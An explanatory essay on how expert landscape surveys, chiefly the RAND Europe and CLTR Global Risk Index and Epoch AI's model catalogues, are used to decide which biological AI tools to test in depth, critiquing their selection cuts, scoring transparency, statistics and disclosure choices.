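# Using expert surveys of AI tools to decide what to test in depth

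## Why testing must be rationed and what a landscape survey does

A landscape survey of AI tools is a broad, shallow assessment in which experts rate many tools or capabilities from published papers, documentation and their own knowledge, without running any of the tools. Its usual purpose is triage, which means quickly deciding which items on a long list need closer examination. Direct tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and costly, and some are hazardous, so testers can cover only a small part of what exists. Landscape surveys are most developed in biology, where RAND Europe, the European arm of the research organisation RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index in September 2025. Their search found 1,131 separate tools, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides on the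 project.

### The tools and the tests

A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is a familiar and beneficial example. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes it as predicting the structure and interactions of life's molecules with unprecedented accuracy. A biologist enters a protein's sequence and gets back a predicted three-dimensional shape, which would otherwise take slow laboratory work to find. Other tools design new proteins, assemble genomes or simulate experiments. These tools are also called "biological design tools", "biological AI models" and "biological foundation models". *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses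 "biological tools" for all of them. Many are run from a command line rather than through a chatbot, and the user has to prepare the input in a particular format, often write scripts, and interpret technical output.

Such tools already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy. Some also have misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning ones that would help someone trying to cause harm. There are several ways to find out whether a given tool has them.

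An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a repeatable test in which someone runs a model on set tasks and scores the result, which makes it possible to compare models. In red-teaming, which is less scripted, people probe a system directly and change their approach as they go to find out what harm it could enable. The Frontier Model Forum, in a 2024 taxonomy of tests, regards this back-and-forth as the key element of the method and notes that red-teaming is used to explore new risks. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI tool than with the resources they had before, such as an internet search. To measure it, researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the model and compare the two groups.

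The word "evaluation" is also used loosely. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2025) uses it for automated tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials. Limiting it to scripted tests is more useful for planning, because a scripted test and a team of people cost different amounts and reveal different things.

### Why so few tools get tested

Most existing test methods were developed for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and they work poorly for biological models. Pannu and colleagues point out that plain-language questions are no use for testing a model that cannot answer them. A biological model needs a computational task suited to its inputs and architecture. For example, the developers of one genomic model adapted an existing performance benchmark for their biosecurity test.

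Scoring the output can be harder still. If a tool proposes a new protein or genetic sequence, somebody currently has to make it and test it to learn whether it works, and if the design might be dangerous, that laboratory work carries a risk of accident. Testing also carries legal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, notes that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish what they find, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. It also says that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive.

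When Pannu and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. Yet more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had already signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release.

### The case for surveying first

In 2024, CLTR advised against extending government testing of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) to biological tools in the near term. Smith, Rose and colleagues made the argument in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. Testing biological tools too was an obvious next step, since the UK government's AI Safety Institute was already testing frontier models and leading companies had voluntarily agreed to let it do so before release.

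Their first objection is that the tools differ too much in their inputs, outputs and architectures. A test of whether a protein design tool could produce something harmful does not apply to a genome assembly tool, which does not design proteins. Running the tools well also takes different skills, so a single trained team could not simply test them one after another.

Smith and colleagues argue that a government can't simply test the riskiest tools, because nobody can yet say which those are. With frontier models, a regulator can use the developer's name or the computing power used in training as a guide, because a handful of companies build the leading systems. But state-of-the-art biological tools come from many university groups and firms, and some needed fairly little computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* likewise calls it an open question how well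 computing power tracks these tools' risk.

This practical difficulty stems from a gap in the threat models, the accounts of who might cause harm and how. Building a biological weapon takes many steps, different tools apply to different steps, and it is unclear which step holds people back most. That may also depend on the actor. A poorly resourced group might gain most from a tool that saves effort, while a well-resourced one might gain most from a tool that extends what is technically possible.

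On this argument, a document-based assessment takes fewer resources per tool, so assessors can cover the broad range without first picking a subset. They should then learn which factors indicate that a tool is risky, or directly identify a risky group.

The claim about cost is plausible, though Smith and colleagues give no figures for it. The claim about learning is weaker. If nobody knows which step is the bottleneck, the experts who rate the tools do not know either, and a survey may only record their uncertainty. It can at least make them commit to a rating for each tool, which shows where they disagree.

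Pannu and colleagues would rely less on threat models to set priorities. They would rank capabilities by the worst consequence each could lead to, and start with those that might contribute to a pandemic. In support, they cite a National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how a future terrorist or malicious state would misuse biology. Evaluators would still need to find out which tools have the highest-ranked capabilities. Reading the documents is the easy way to start, so a survey complements this ranking.

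Pannu and colleagues want tests before a model's release, but a survey based on published papers will often identify a tool after its release. Zakaria stresses that developers cannot recall an openly released tool. The survey is then too late to prevent access to that tool, and is useful for what people can learn from it about the next one. Smith and colleagues describe using the survey to select "future models" for testing.

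A survey also depends on the quality of the available literature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on both language models and biological tools and found it nascent, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. The paper concluded that the literature of the time did not suggest an immediate risk from either. That conclusion predates several generations of models, but the criticism of methods matters for anyone who rates tools from papers. Developers report the tasks they cared about, so if a paper does not mention a harmful use, the tool may be incapable of it, or nobody may have tried.

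*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a companion piece by the same authors, recommends that the UK's science and technology department lead regular risk assessments across the broad range of tools, drawing on scientific and professional literature and consultation with experts. It also recommends voluntary guidelines for developers and research into technical safeguards. *From Turing to Tomorrow* presents this as the gentler alternative to a proposal that governments identify the riskiest tools, require assessments of them and limit access to qualified researchers.

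### From survey to test and back

Smith and colleagues outline a process that starts with a survey, followed by tests where there is a reason for them.

The survey starts with sub-categories of tools, such as all those that design proteins, and may identify some as high-risk. The assessors then ask whether the literature and the experts already provide enough information for the decision at hand, as they often might. If a published paper plainly demonstrates a worrying capability, a government could move straight to safeguards, because a test would only confirm what it already knew. A high-risk sub-category becomes a candidate for testing when the existing information is not enough to decide.

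Red-teaming then comes before automated evaluation, because the author of an automated test has to know what to test for, and people probing a model can discover that. If a red team finds that a model can provide a certain kind of harmful information, that finding becomes the specification for an automated evaluation, which measures the same ability in later models. The red team doesn't have to start again and can spend its limited time looking for unknown problems. Automated results can also guide red-teaming. If an evaluation shows that a model can give harmful information in one domain, red-teamers have reason to look for similar information in a neighbouring one.

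The weak point of this loop is that a missed tool, meaning a dangerous tool that the survey rated as needing no action, never enters it. No step has testers sample the groups that the survey passed over, so the mistake lasts at least until the next survey. The wording of the sequence also comes from work on chatbots. "Eliciting harmful information" is an awkward description of testing a protein design tool, which returns sequences or structures that may be harmful or harmless, and the user cannot tell which by looking at them.

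The CLTR argument treats the skill needed to run a biological tool as a fixed property of the tool. Since 2024, AI agents, which are general-purpose models that plan and use other software on their own, have been changing how much skill a user needs. The Frontier Model Forum reports evaluations in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at an initial level. It warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that testers don't see when they examine either one alone. A survey that scores tools one by one can miss these capabilities too.

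Ratings of a tool's maturity (how well developed it is) and availability (how easily an outsider can obtain and use it) may therefore go out of date even if the tool itself doesn't change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, allows for this in its risk tiers, which depend on capability, accessibility and possible consequences together and vary with context.

### When the test is itself a hazard

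Smith and colleagues give another reason for starting with documents. To test whether a tool can complete a step in making a biological weapon, someone has to specify the step and work out how to carry it out with the tool. The finished test is then guidance for that step, so creating it poses what they call a proliferation risk, even if the tool fails.

Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that publishing test reports can spread harmful details and alert malicious readers to possibilities they had overlooked. It suggests publishing the research question, the general method and the main findings. Fully specified threat models and detailed methods would go only to trusted networks, while specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets would stay with the few parties who need them. How widely to share some of this information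 depends on the result, and a finding that points to an exploitable weakness should not be made public until developers have fixed it. As a result, the most alarming test results are the least likely to reach the outside experts who rate tools in the next survey.

Researchers reduce the danger by testing on harmless stand-ins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them benign proxy tasks and gives culturing low-risk bacteria as an example. Participants in a workshop behind RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* asked for investment in safe proxy environments. But the more closely a proxy resembles the dangerous task, the more it reveals about the tool and the more of the original hazard it is likely to bring back.

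Smith and colleagues conclude that where documents and experts give enough information for a decision, the extra biosecurity risk and cost of a test "are unlikely to be justified". They leave open "which, if any" future models should undergo evaluation, and would decide whether tests are needed as the surveys proceed. This approach doesn't permanently exclude any tool from testing, but it requires that a test's result be capable of changing what somebody does.

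Surveys are safer than tests but still carry some of the same hazard, since a malicious reader can use a public ranking of tools by danger to find the most dangerous ones. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the planned successor to the 2025 index, would put high-level summaries on a public website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government audiences.

### Three jobs that need different evidence

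Supporters of surveys expect to use them to choose what to test, estimate trajectories and allocate resources. These uses are often listed together, but a survey could work well for one and badly for another.

Choosing what to test is the most modest use of the index. Zakaria presents the index as a help in prioritising tools "for deeper assessment" and recommends urgent evaluation and red-teaming of the priority tools. A rough order is enough for this, because the serious error is to leave out a dangerous tool. If the ten tools that go forward include the most dangerous ones, it hardly matters whether the raters ordered the fourth and seventh correctly.

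Estimating trajectories means judging how fast capabilities are growing and when they might reach a level that calls for action. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and promises early alerts from its observatory, which would follow new tools as they emerge. A single survey can count tools and record their release dates, but it cannot show that they are becoming more dangerous. That requires repeated surveys with the same categories and scale, since otherwise a rise in scores may reflect a new panel of raters.

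Allocating resources is the most demanding use of a survey because it requires quantities as well as rankings. RAND expects its assessments to support proportionate regulation and more efficient oversight, and Smith and colleagues hoped theirs would help prioritise research into safeguards. Red and amber labels show which tools worry the raters more, but not how much more, or how far a given sum of money would reduce the danger. Testing the highest-rated tool may even be a poor use of the budget if the papers behind its rating have already established what it can do.

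## The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools

Researchers at RAND Europe and CLTR built the Global Risk Index mainly for choosing what to test. RAND lists the authors as Toby Webster, Barbara Del Castello and Sana Zakaria from RAND, and Richard Moulange, James Walker and Cassidy Nelson from CLTR. According to Zakaria, they wanted to describe the current state of the art and develop a structured, repeatable way to assess a tool's risk.

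The procedure has six steps. The researchers define categories of tools, search for tools, shortlist some, assess the landscape as a whole, assess the shortlisted tools one by one, and combine each tool's ratings into a composite score. The results that people quote come from the last two steps, but the first three determine which tools can get a score.

### From eight categories to 1,131 tools

Zakaria lists these categories:

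- viral vector design (modifying viruses to carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools sorts tools by task, which suits a survey meant to guide testing. Tools that do similar work are more likely to share a test, so if several tools in one category had worrying ratings, a testing team would know what skills it needs. The categories also help with the search for tools, because an empty one would be an obvious sign that the researchers had overlooked a field.

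Zakaria acknowledges that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, and the boundaries between specialised design tools, biological foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many biological tasks) and general-purpose AI are blurring. A foundation model trained on genomes could plausibly belong under genome design, pathogen property prediction, or both. If the researchers file it under one heading, they may rate it only for the tasks that heading suggests.

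The researchers found 890 tools through a literature search, another 196 by canvassing experts, and 45 more through a targeted search, for a total of 1,131. Zakaria describes all of these as unique, so each tool is counted under only one source. The 241 tools from experts and the targeted search, more than a fifth of the collection, therefore appear to be ones that a survey relying on the literature search alone would have missed.

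The overlap between searches could be used to estimate how many tools all three missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching fish twice and checking the overlap. Here, the overlap would be the share of the experts' suggestions that the literature search had already found. If that share were 70%, the literature search probably found about 70% of all tools. Dividing its 890 tools by 0.7 gives roughly 1,270 in existence, or 140 more than the researchers collected. If the share were only half, the estimate would be 1,780, with about 650 missing. Even these estimates would probably be too low, because experts learn about tools from the same papers. The calculation can't be done from Zakaria's slides, which give only the counts after duplicates were removed.

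RAND describes the collection as "publicly available tools", so the survey excludes models that a company keeps for its own use or that a state develops in secret, however capable they are.

Sources differ on the total number of tools. Zakaria's slides, from a webinar in January 2026, give 1,131, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives 1,107, citing CLTR's web page for the index. Both give 76 countries of origin, so they almost certainly describe the same collection. RAND's "more than 1,100" fits either total. Late additions or a second removal of duplicates could account for the gap of 24 tools, but neither source explains it. The 1,131 figure may not be final, because the slide with the search counts is stamped "not cleared for public release", although it is in the version that went online. The difference matters little, since the 57 tools that the researchers eventually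 scored are about 5% of either total. The calculations below use 1,131 because its components are known.

### The two cuts

The researchers first reduced the collection to 367 tools with "potential frontier capabilities", meaning they might be among the most advanced of their kind. They then chose a "minimal set" of 57 from those, and only these 57 got a score.

| Stage | Tools | Share of all tools found |
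|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,131 | 100% |
| Potential frontier capabilities | 367 | 32% |
| Minimal set, scored | 57 | 5% |
| Rated Red | 13 | 1.1% |

The first cut removed 764 tools for lacking frontier capabilities. That is sensible for a study of the state of the art, but riskier for a study meant to find dangerous tools. Frontier tools tend to be new, and most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research. An older tool with good documentation and a simple interface might be more useful to somebody with little training. Such a tool could have scored highly on maturity and availability, one of the two things the index rates, but the researchers had already excluded it. Excluding it does no harm if a newer tool does the same job better and is just as easy to get. If the newer tool is closed or hard to run, the older one may pose the greater risk.

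Zakaria explains that in the second cut, the researchers chose the 57 tools to balance the range of tasks within each category, the variety of tool types and architectures, and different capabilities relevant to misuse. They were trying to cover the field with as few tools as possible, so the 57 are not simply the most advanced on the list.

This left 310 tools that the researchers had marked as potentially frontier but did not score. Leaving them unscored is reasonable if each scored tool represents others like it. A testing team should then follow up a Red rating by looking at similar tools among the 310, and would want a list of them. But a team that treats an unscored tool as Green has in effect missed it, since no one has judged it harmless.

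Before scoring individual tools, the researchers assessed the landscape as a whole. Zakaria lists time of release, geographical location, "risk chain mapping" and "potential for change" as parts of the assessment. Risk chain mapping presumably means placing tools along the steps between a harmful intention and actual harm, which was the gap that Smith and colleagues had seen in existing threat models. The full collection of tools comes from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists come from 24. A government that wanted to examine all the finalists before their next versions came out would need the cooperation of developers in many countries where it has no authority.

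### Two ratings and a colour

In the fifth step, the researchers rated each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability. In the sixth, they combined each tool's ratings into a composite score, which determined whether the tool was Red, Amber or Green.

Other descriptions split the second rating in two. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter about catastrophic biological risks, has an entry on CLTR's work that lists accessibility and technological maturity separately. These are different properties, since a student's prototype may be free to download but barely work, while a polished commercial product may be available only to approved customers.

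Combining capability with access makes sense because a tool with dangerous capabilities that runs only on its developer's own servers is a smaller immediate threat than the same tool on a public website, and a tool that anyone can download is no threat if it has no harmful capabilities. The colour should therefore depend on both ratings, but neither Zakaria nor RAND gives the formula.

The formula for combining the two ratings can decide the result. For example, one tool might have very worrying capabilities but strict access controls, while another has moderate capabilities but anyone can download it. Adding the two ratings might make both tools Amber. If a very high capability rating were enough for Red, the first tool would be Red whatever its access controls. If Red required high ratings on both dimensions, neither tool would be Red. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes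 the high rating of some tools to "dangerous capabilities and accessibility", which is closest to the last rule. But this is another group's paraphrase, and it doesn't establish how the index rates a tool that is high on one dimension and low on the other.

To repeat the scoring, a reader would also need the scale for each dimension, the evidence that justified each level, and the scores at which Green becomes Amber and Amber becomes Red. None of this is in Zakaria's slides or RAND's summaries. The full publication, subtitled "Summary Assessment & Methods Report", is the natural place to look.

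The two accounts also give little detail about who did the scoring. RAND credits the classification to the six authors. Outside experts helped to find tools, but neither account states whether any of them also rated tools, how many people rated each one, whether the raters worked independently before comparing their answers, or how the team settled disagreements. These details affect how far a testing team can rely on a colour. If several people rated a tool separately and all chose Red, the team has good reason to start with it. If they were split between Green and Red and agreed on Amber after a discussion, the tool may need testing just as much because the documents do not settle what it can do, but the final colour would not show that the raters had disagreed.

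### The results

Of the 57 tools, 13 were rated Red, 15 Amber and 29 Green. Zakaria's chart shows these groups as percentages and labels each with a course of action: 23% "recommended action", 26% "consider action" and 51% "no immediate action required". The last label doesn't mean that a tool is safe, and the rating could change if a developer adds a new function or releases a model that was previously private.

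Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short hackathon paper, that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category. The paper is a weak source for details of the index because its list of categories does not match Zakaria's eight. Even if the claim is right, it is weak evidence about protein engineering as a field, because the number of Red tools in a category depends partly on how many tools the index's researchers selected from it. With 57 tools in eight categories, there are about seven tools per category, and fewer than two of those are Red on average. One or two different choices in shortlisting could change which category comes first.

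The other prominent result is that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a different measure, that 82.5% of the 57 tools (47 tools) had at least one open-source component. The two percentages are not comparable. For example, a tool whose developer published the code but withheld the trained model would count towards the 82.5%, even though an outsider could not simply download and run it.

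The 61.5% figure, whether quoted alone or set beside the others, does not show whether Red tools are more or less likely than other tools to be fully open. That comparison requires the share of Amber and Green tools that are fully open. Even then it would be partly circular, because availability counts towards the score. If open tools score higher for being open, more of them will be rated Red, whatever their capabilities.

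*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, in the same analysis, tools' misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with their accessibility. This finding is better for this purpose because it compares the two dimensions before they are combined. If developers routinely restricted access to their more hazardous tools, the more capable tools should have been harder to obtain, but the researchers did not find that pattern.

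However, the sample included only 57 tools. At that size, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 would not normally reach statistical significance, so the study could have missed a modest tendency to restrict more hazardous tools. The researchers also selected tools for advanced capabilities, and a correlation across the whole field can be hard to detect within a group of similar tools. The result is good evidence against a strong and general habit of restricting hazardous tools, but it does not rule out that some developers restrict them.

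The figure of 61.5% also looks more precise than it is. It describes thirteen tools, so reclassifying one would move it to about 54% or 69%. "Eight of thirteen" is the better way to report it.

### What the 23% refers to

In the index, 23% of the 57 scored tools were Red. This figure is not a rate for biological AI tools in general, because the researchers chose which tools to score and the other 1,074 have no rating.

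Both cuts affect the percentage of tools rated Red. The first kept tools with advanced capabilities, which probably made Red ratings more common than they would be in the full collection. The effect of the second is harder to predict. The researchers wanted the final set to include different misuse-relevant capabilities, which would tend to raise the share of Red tools. But they also wanted a range of tasks in every category, which may have brought in harmless tools.

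As a result, the figure cannot be applied even to the 367 tools on the longer list. If the researchers had scored all of them and 10% had come out Red, there would be 37 Red tools, of which the minimal set would contain 13, leaving 24 unidentified. At a rate of 23%, there would be about 84 Red tools, with 71 unidentified. The selection may also have caught every Red tool. The published totals are consistent with all three cases, so a testing team cannot tell from them whether the Red list is complete or contains fewer than a sixth of the tools that belong on it.

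Dividing 13 by 1,131 gives 1.1%, which is a minimum rather than an estimate. It would be correct only if every tool the researchers did not score would have been Green or Amber.

The researchers could answer the question by drawing a random sample of, say, 60 of the 1,074 unrated tools and scoring them with the same method. If none were rated Red, the true share of Red tools among the 1,074 would probably be below about 5%. This would take roughly as much work as the original scoring, and most of it would go on tools that turn out to be uninteresting. The researchers wanted to find priorities, so they understandably spent their time on advanced tools instead.

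The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% "of the highest-performing tools" had high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. This wording avoids the worst misreading, that the 23% refers to all tools, but it is still slightly inaccurate because "highest-performing" suggests that someone ranked the tools by performance and picked the top ones. The researchers instead took a balanced selection from a longer list of potentially advanced tools, and some of the 310 they left out may perform better than some of the 57 they selected. "Of 57 advanced tools selected for detailed assessment" would be exact.

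RAND's own summary is imprecise in another way. It says the researchers "evaluated" more than 1,100 tools before shortlisting 57. They looked at the whole collection at least closely enough to sort it, but "evaluated" could suggest that they assessed each tool's potential for misuse.

The wording matters because other publications repeat figures from the index. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that October, cited it. The description of the 13 tools has changed from one document to another. On Zakaria's slides they are tools for which the researchers recommend action, and in RAND's summary they are a high priority for risk mitigation. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* they are "potentially dangerous", and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they have "high misuse potential". The first two descriptions are advice about what to do next,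 which is closer to what a survey of documents can support. The other two are claims about the tools, and a reader could easily suppose that somebody had tested them.

### Withheld names

The published index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people who might misuse the tools, and they adopted the same policy in their own paper.

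There is a good case for withholding the names of the tools on the Red list. All the tools are public, and most were collected from the literature, so an experienced biologist could assemble a similar list by judging which tools matter. Somebody with less experience could not easily make that judgement, and a published Red list would supply it, along with a note of which tools are easy to obtain. Withholding the names therefore does little to stop a well-resourced group but probably does more against an individual with limited training.

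The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the ratings. A protein engineer who reads that 13 tools are Red can't point out that the researchers misunderstood one of them, or that a paper exaggerated what its tool can do. Outsiders also can't spot a dangerous tool in the Green group or an important one missing from the 57.

Manlangit and colleagues tried to build on the index as outsiders, without the names of the tools in it. They wanted to find out which laws and policies in the United States and Britain apply to protein engineering tools. As a substitute for the index's tools, they took 361 protein engineering models from data compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. They could assign 103 of these to a country, using the affiliation of each paper's corresponding author, and found 42 American models and 11 British ones. But Epoch AI had classed some influential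 protein models as general-purpose and left out others. They accept that their set is a proxy for the one in the index, but they cannot compare the two lists to find out how close it is.

Partial disclosure could allow some of the checking. The authors could give the tools' names and the scoring rules, in confidence, to a panel that had no part in the first assessment, and publish how often the two panels agreed. They could also tell each developer its tool's rating privately and invite corrections. Developers have an interest in a lower rating, but they also know their tools best and could point out limitations that the paper did not mention.

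If the 57 sets of scores were published without names but with each tool's category, country and release date, anyone who knows the field could often identify the tool, because each category has only a few. Publishing only the scores would make the tools much harder to identify. Readers could still see how the two ratings combine into a colour and how many tools lie close to a boundary.

### What the authors recommend

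RAND assigns a response to each colour. Red tools are a high priority for risk mitigation. Amber tools need a case-by-case follow-up assessment. For Green tools, in Zakaria's wording, no immediate action is required.

On this reading, the Amber tools are the natural candidates for testing, because the researchers could not decide about them from the documents and a test could raise or lower their rating. Testing them would also fit the sequence that Smith and colleagues outlined. But Zakaria's call for urgent evaluation and red-teaming concerns the "priority tools", which are most obviously the Red ones.

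The two recommendations can be reconciled, because a safeguard has to be designed against something specific. A tool might be rated Red from documents because a paper reports a hazardous capability in detail, or only because the tool's general purpose and open release alarmed the raters. In the first case, a test would add little. In the second, somebody should find out what the tool can do before spending money on restricting it, particularly if it is also useful in medicine. A testing team cannot tell which case applies from the colour alone, so it would need to see the reasons behind the rating, which matter more for its decision than whether the tool is Red or Amber.

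The usefulness of a test also depends on how the developer has released the tool. Developers can no longer withdraw access to the eight fully open Red tools, but test results could still help DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, screen their customers' orders better. The developers of the other five Red tools may not have released everything, and a test result could affect whether they release the rest. A team that could run only a few tests might reasonably begin with those five, although the index gives extra weight to tools that are already available.

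Another of the five recommendations on Zakaria's slides is to invest in technical safeguards and oversight. In its more detailed summary, RAND recommends checking a tool's potential for misuse before it is developed and deployed, and funding proportionate safeguards for both data and models. A developer could apply the same framework to a tool still in preparation, while there is time to leave out some of the training data or delay the release, but would need the full scoring rules to do so.

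Zakaria also recommends periodic assessments to monitor trends, which RAND's planned observatory would carry out. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers chose them, so a set chosen now by the same rules would probably be quite different. Zakaria further recommends international coordination, and the spread of the finalists across 24 countries is a strong argument for it.

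The remaining recommendation is to improve future assessments with cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling, which suggests that the first edition did little of either. Neither of its two ratings measures a tool's benefits. Two tools with the same capabilities and availability would get the same colour, even if thousands of vaccine researchers relied on one and hardly anybody used the other. That is acceptable when the colour is used only to choose which tool to examine next, because examining a tool takes nothing away from its users. Restricting access does take something away from them, so a government considering a restriction would also need an estimate of the tool's benefits.

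## Catalogues of biological AI tools

The Global Risk Index had to compile a long list of tools before rating any of them. Other groups publish such lists without ratings. A catalogue of this kind typically records each tool's developer, task and release date, how outsiders can get it, and the developer's safeguards against misuse. Readers can check most of these details against the tool's paper or website. Careful experts can read the same paper and still disagree about a danger rating, because it is a judgement about what somebody could do with the tool.

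A testing team can quickly narrow a catalogue with filters, for example to downloadable models that predict the properties of pathogens. But filters don't rank tools by danger. A model may lack safeguards because it poses little risk, and developers are more likely to add safeguards to models that worry them. A team that tested only models without safeguards could therefore miss some of the most capable ones.

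### Epoch AI's two catalogues

Epoch AI, the research organisation whose data Manlangit and colleagues used as a substitute for the index's tools, has published two catalogues. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes the earlier one, which has over 360 models. Epoch AI compiled it mainly from a literature review, adding models from leading industry laboratories, the bibliographies of notable papers and contributors' suggestions. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* reports 368 models as of 1 June 2025 and warns that some important ones are probably missing.

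Nearly all of the 368 records give a model's developer, task and publication date, but only 87 have an entry for how accessible the model is. Availability counts towards a tool's score in the Global Risk Index, so anyone rating these models would have to look up access for the other 281. Many of the other fields concern training, such as hardware and computing power, and are more useful for studying growth than for rating models.

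Villalobos and Atanasov found that fewer than 3% of the models had any safeguards, although the most capable ones tended to have more. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards.

The later catalogue, which the funder Sentinel Bio commissioned, lists 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Epoch AI searched two large academic indexes and a chemistry preprint server by keyword and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers, far too many for its staff to read. A language model read each title and abstract and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the paper belonged. Epoch AI kept the "maybe" papers along with the "yes" papers because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an irrelevant one. The language model then screened the full texts of the remaining papers in the same way.

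Another language model filled in the fields for the remaining papers and supported most entries with a verbatim quotation from the paper. The quotations are a good precaution because they let a person check an entry without reading the whole paper.

Researchers reviewed every field for only 72 "notable" models, which were heavily cited, had a prominent developer or met similar criteria. The other 1,124 have only AI-assisted annotations, except that staff checked every entry that listed a safeguard.

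Epoch AI gives no error rate for either the filtering or the annotations. Filtering errors could matter a lot because the process discarded about 33,000 papers. Even if biologists read a random sample of 300 discarded papers and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, about 330 papers would have been wrongly discarded, each with at least one model, compared with the 1,196 models in the catalogue. An error rate for the annotations would have been easier to get, because the researchers who reviewed the 72 notable models could have counted their corrections. But prominent papers may be easier to annotate than others, so that rate would probably have been lower than the rate for the whole catalogue.

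### What the safeguards figure covers

In the later catalogue, 3.2% of models have documented safeguards. This figure includes frontier language models, which Epoch AI also lists and 95% of which have safeguards. Among the other models, the share is 1.4%, which is the more relevant figure for biological AI tools. The published percentages are consistent with about 38 models having safeguards, roughly 21 of them frontier language models and 17 specialised biological models.

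The manual check could remove safeguards that the language model had wrongly reported, but outside the notable group it could not find ones that the language model had missed. If the language model missed a third of them, about 25 biological models would have safeguards rather than 17, which is still only 2%. The conclusion that safeguards are rare would therefore hold despite annotation errors of this size, but it still depends on documentation, since a developer may screen users without mentioning it in a paper.

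The earlier catalogue's count included risk evaluations as safeguards, while the later report gives them separately, and the two catalogues cover different models. Their safeguard figures, under 3% and 3.2%, therefore do not show that developers have become more careful.

Even fewer of the 1,196 models (2.3%) have a documented test for hazardous capabilities. Frontier language models account for 68% of those, which leaves about nine other models. A survey of biological tools can therefore hardly ever draw on a developer's own safety tests, and raters must infer what a tool can do from papers written for other purposes.

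Epoch AI also did not judge whether the safeguards work, and some do not work well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a genomic model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained the model further and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. A catalogue would still record the original filtering as a safeguard.

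Epoch AI publishes the names of the 1,196 models, which lets outsiders spot missing ones. The Global Risk Index, by contrast, withholds the names of the tools it scored. Epoch AI redacts the safeguard entries but shares them on request with people who have a legitimate interest. The redaction protects details of existing safeguards, but it does little to hide which models have none, since almost 99% of the biological models lack them.

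### The Risk Index Observatory

A catalogue begins to go out of date as soon as its compilers stop searching. RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory is meant to solve this by finding and rating tools continuously. Automated web searches would detect new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the field would then process the technical descriptions, make a preliminary risk assessment and suggest which tools experts should review first. The results would go into dashboards, and only trusted government audiences would have access to the detailed ones.

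Epoch AI has shown that language models can reduce tens of thousands of papers to a usable list, but the observatory's screening would be harder. A paper normally states whether it introduces a protein design model, but often not whether the model could help somebody cause harm, because its developers may never have considered it. If the screening gave a dangerous tool a low priority, the tool might be missed without any person having assessed it.

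RAND could first test the screening on the 57 tools that the Global Risk Index has already scored, by counting how many of the 13 Red tools the language model marks for review. Marking all 13 would be encouraging but weak evidence, because with so few cases the true miss rate could still be about a fifth. The result would be worthless if the model had learned from the same 57 ratings. A better test would have experts regularly review a random sample of the tools that the screening ranked lowest.

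The second part of the project is a calculator in which developers would enter a model's characteristics and planned form of release, then receive an estimate of its risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Unlike surveys of published tools, the calculator could help while the developer can still change the release. It relies on honest and well-informed answers, and a developer could adjust them until the result looked acceptable. RAND says that the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, which removes one reason to adjust them in this way.

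Most of the observatory was still planned in 2026. In January, Zakaria described its components as future work. RAND writes that it "is developing" the platform, that automated search and screening will follow "eventually", and that the calculator has yet to be built. A 1 June project entry on RAND's *terrorism risk management* page describes the observatory in the present tense, as "continuously updated", but mentions no component that anyone could use. The finished work at that point was the 2025 index.

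### How tools go missing

Literature searches miss tools that nobody has written about. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use. Universities produced most of the models in its catalogue, but that may partly be because academics have to publish and companies don't. Literature searches can also miss tools that appear only as code in an online repository, and private adaptations of public models. Such adaptations may be common, since 253 of the 1,196 models in the catalogue were adaptations of earlier ones.

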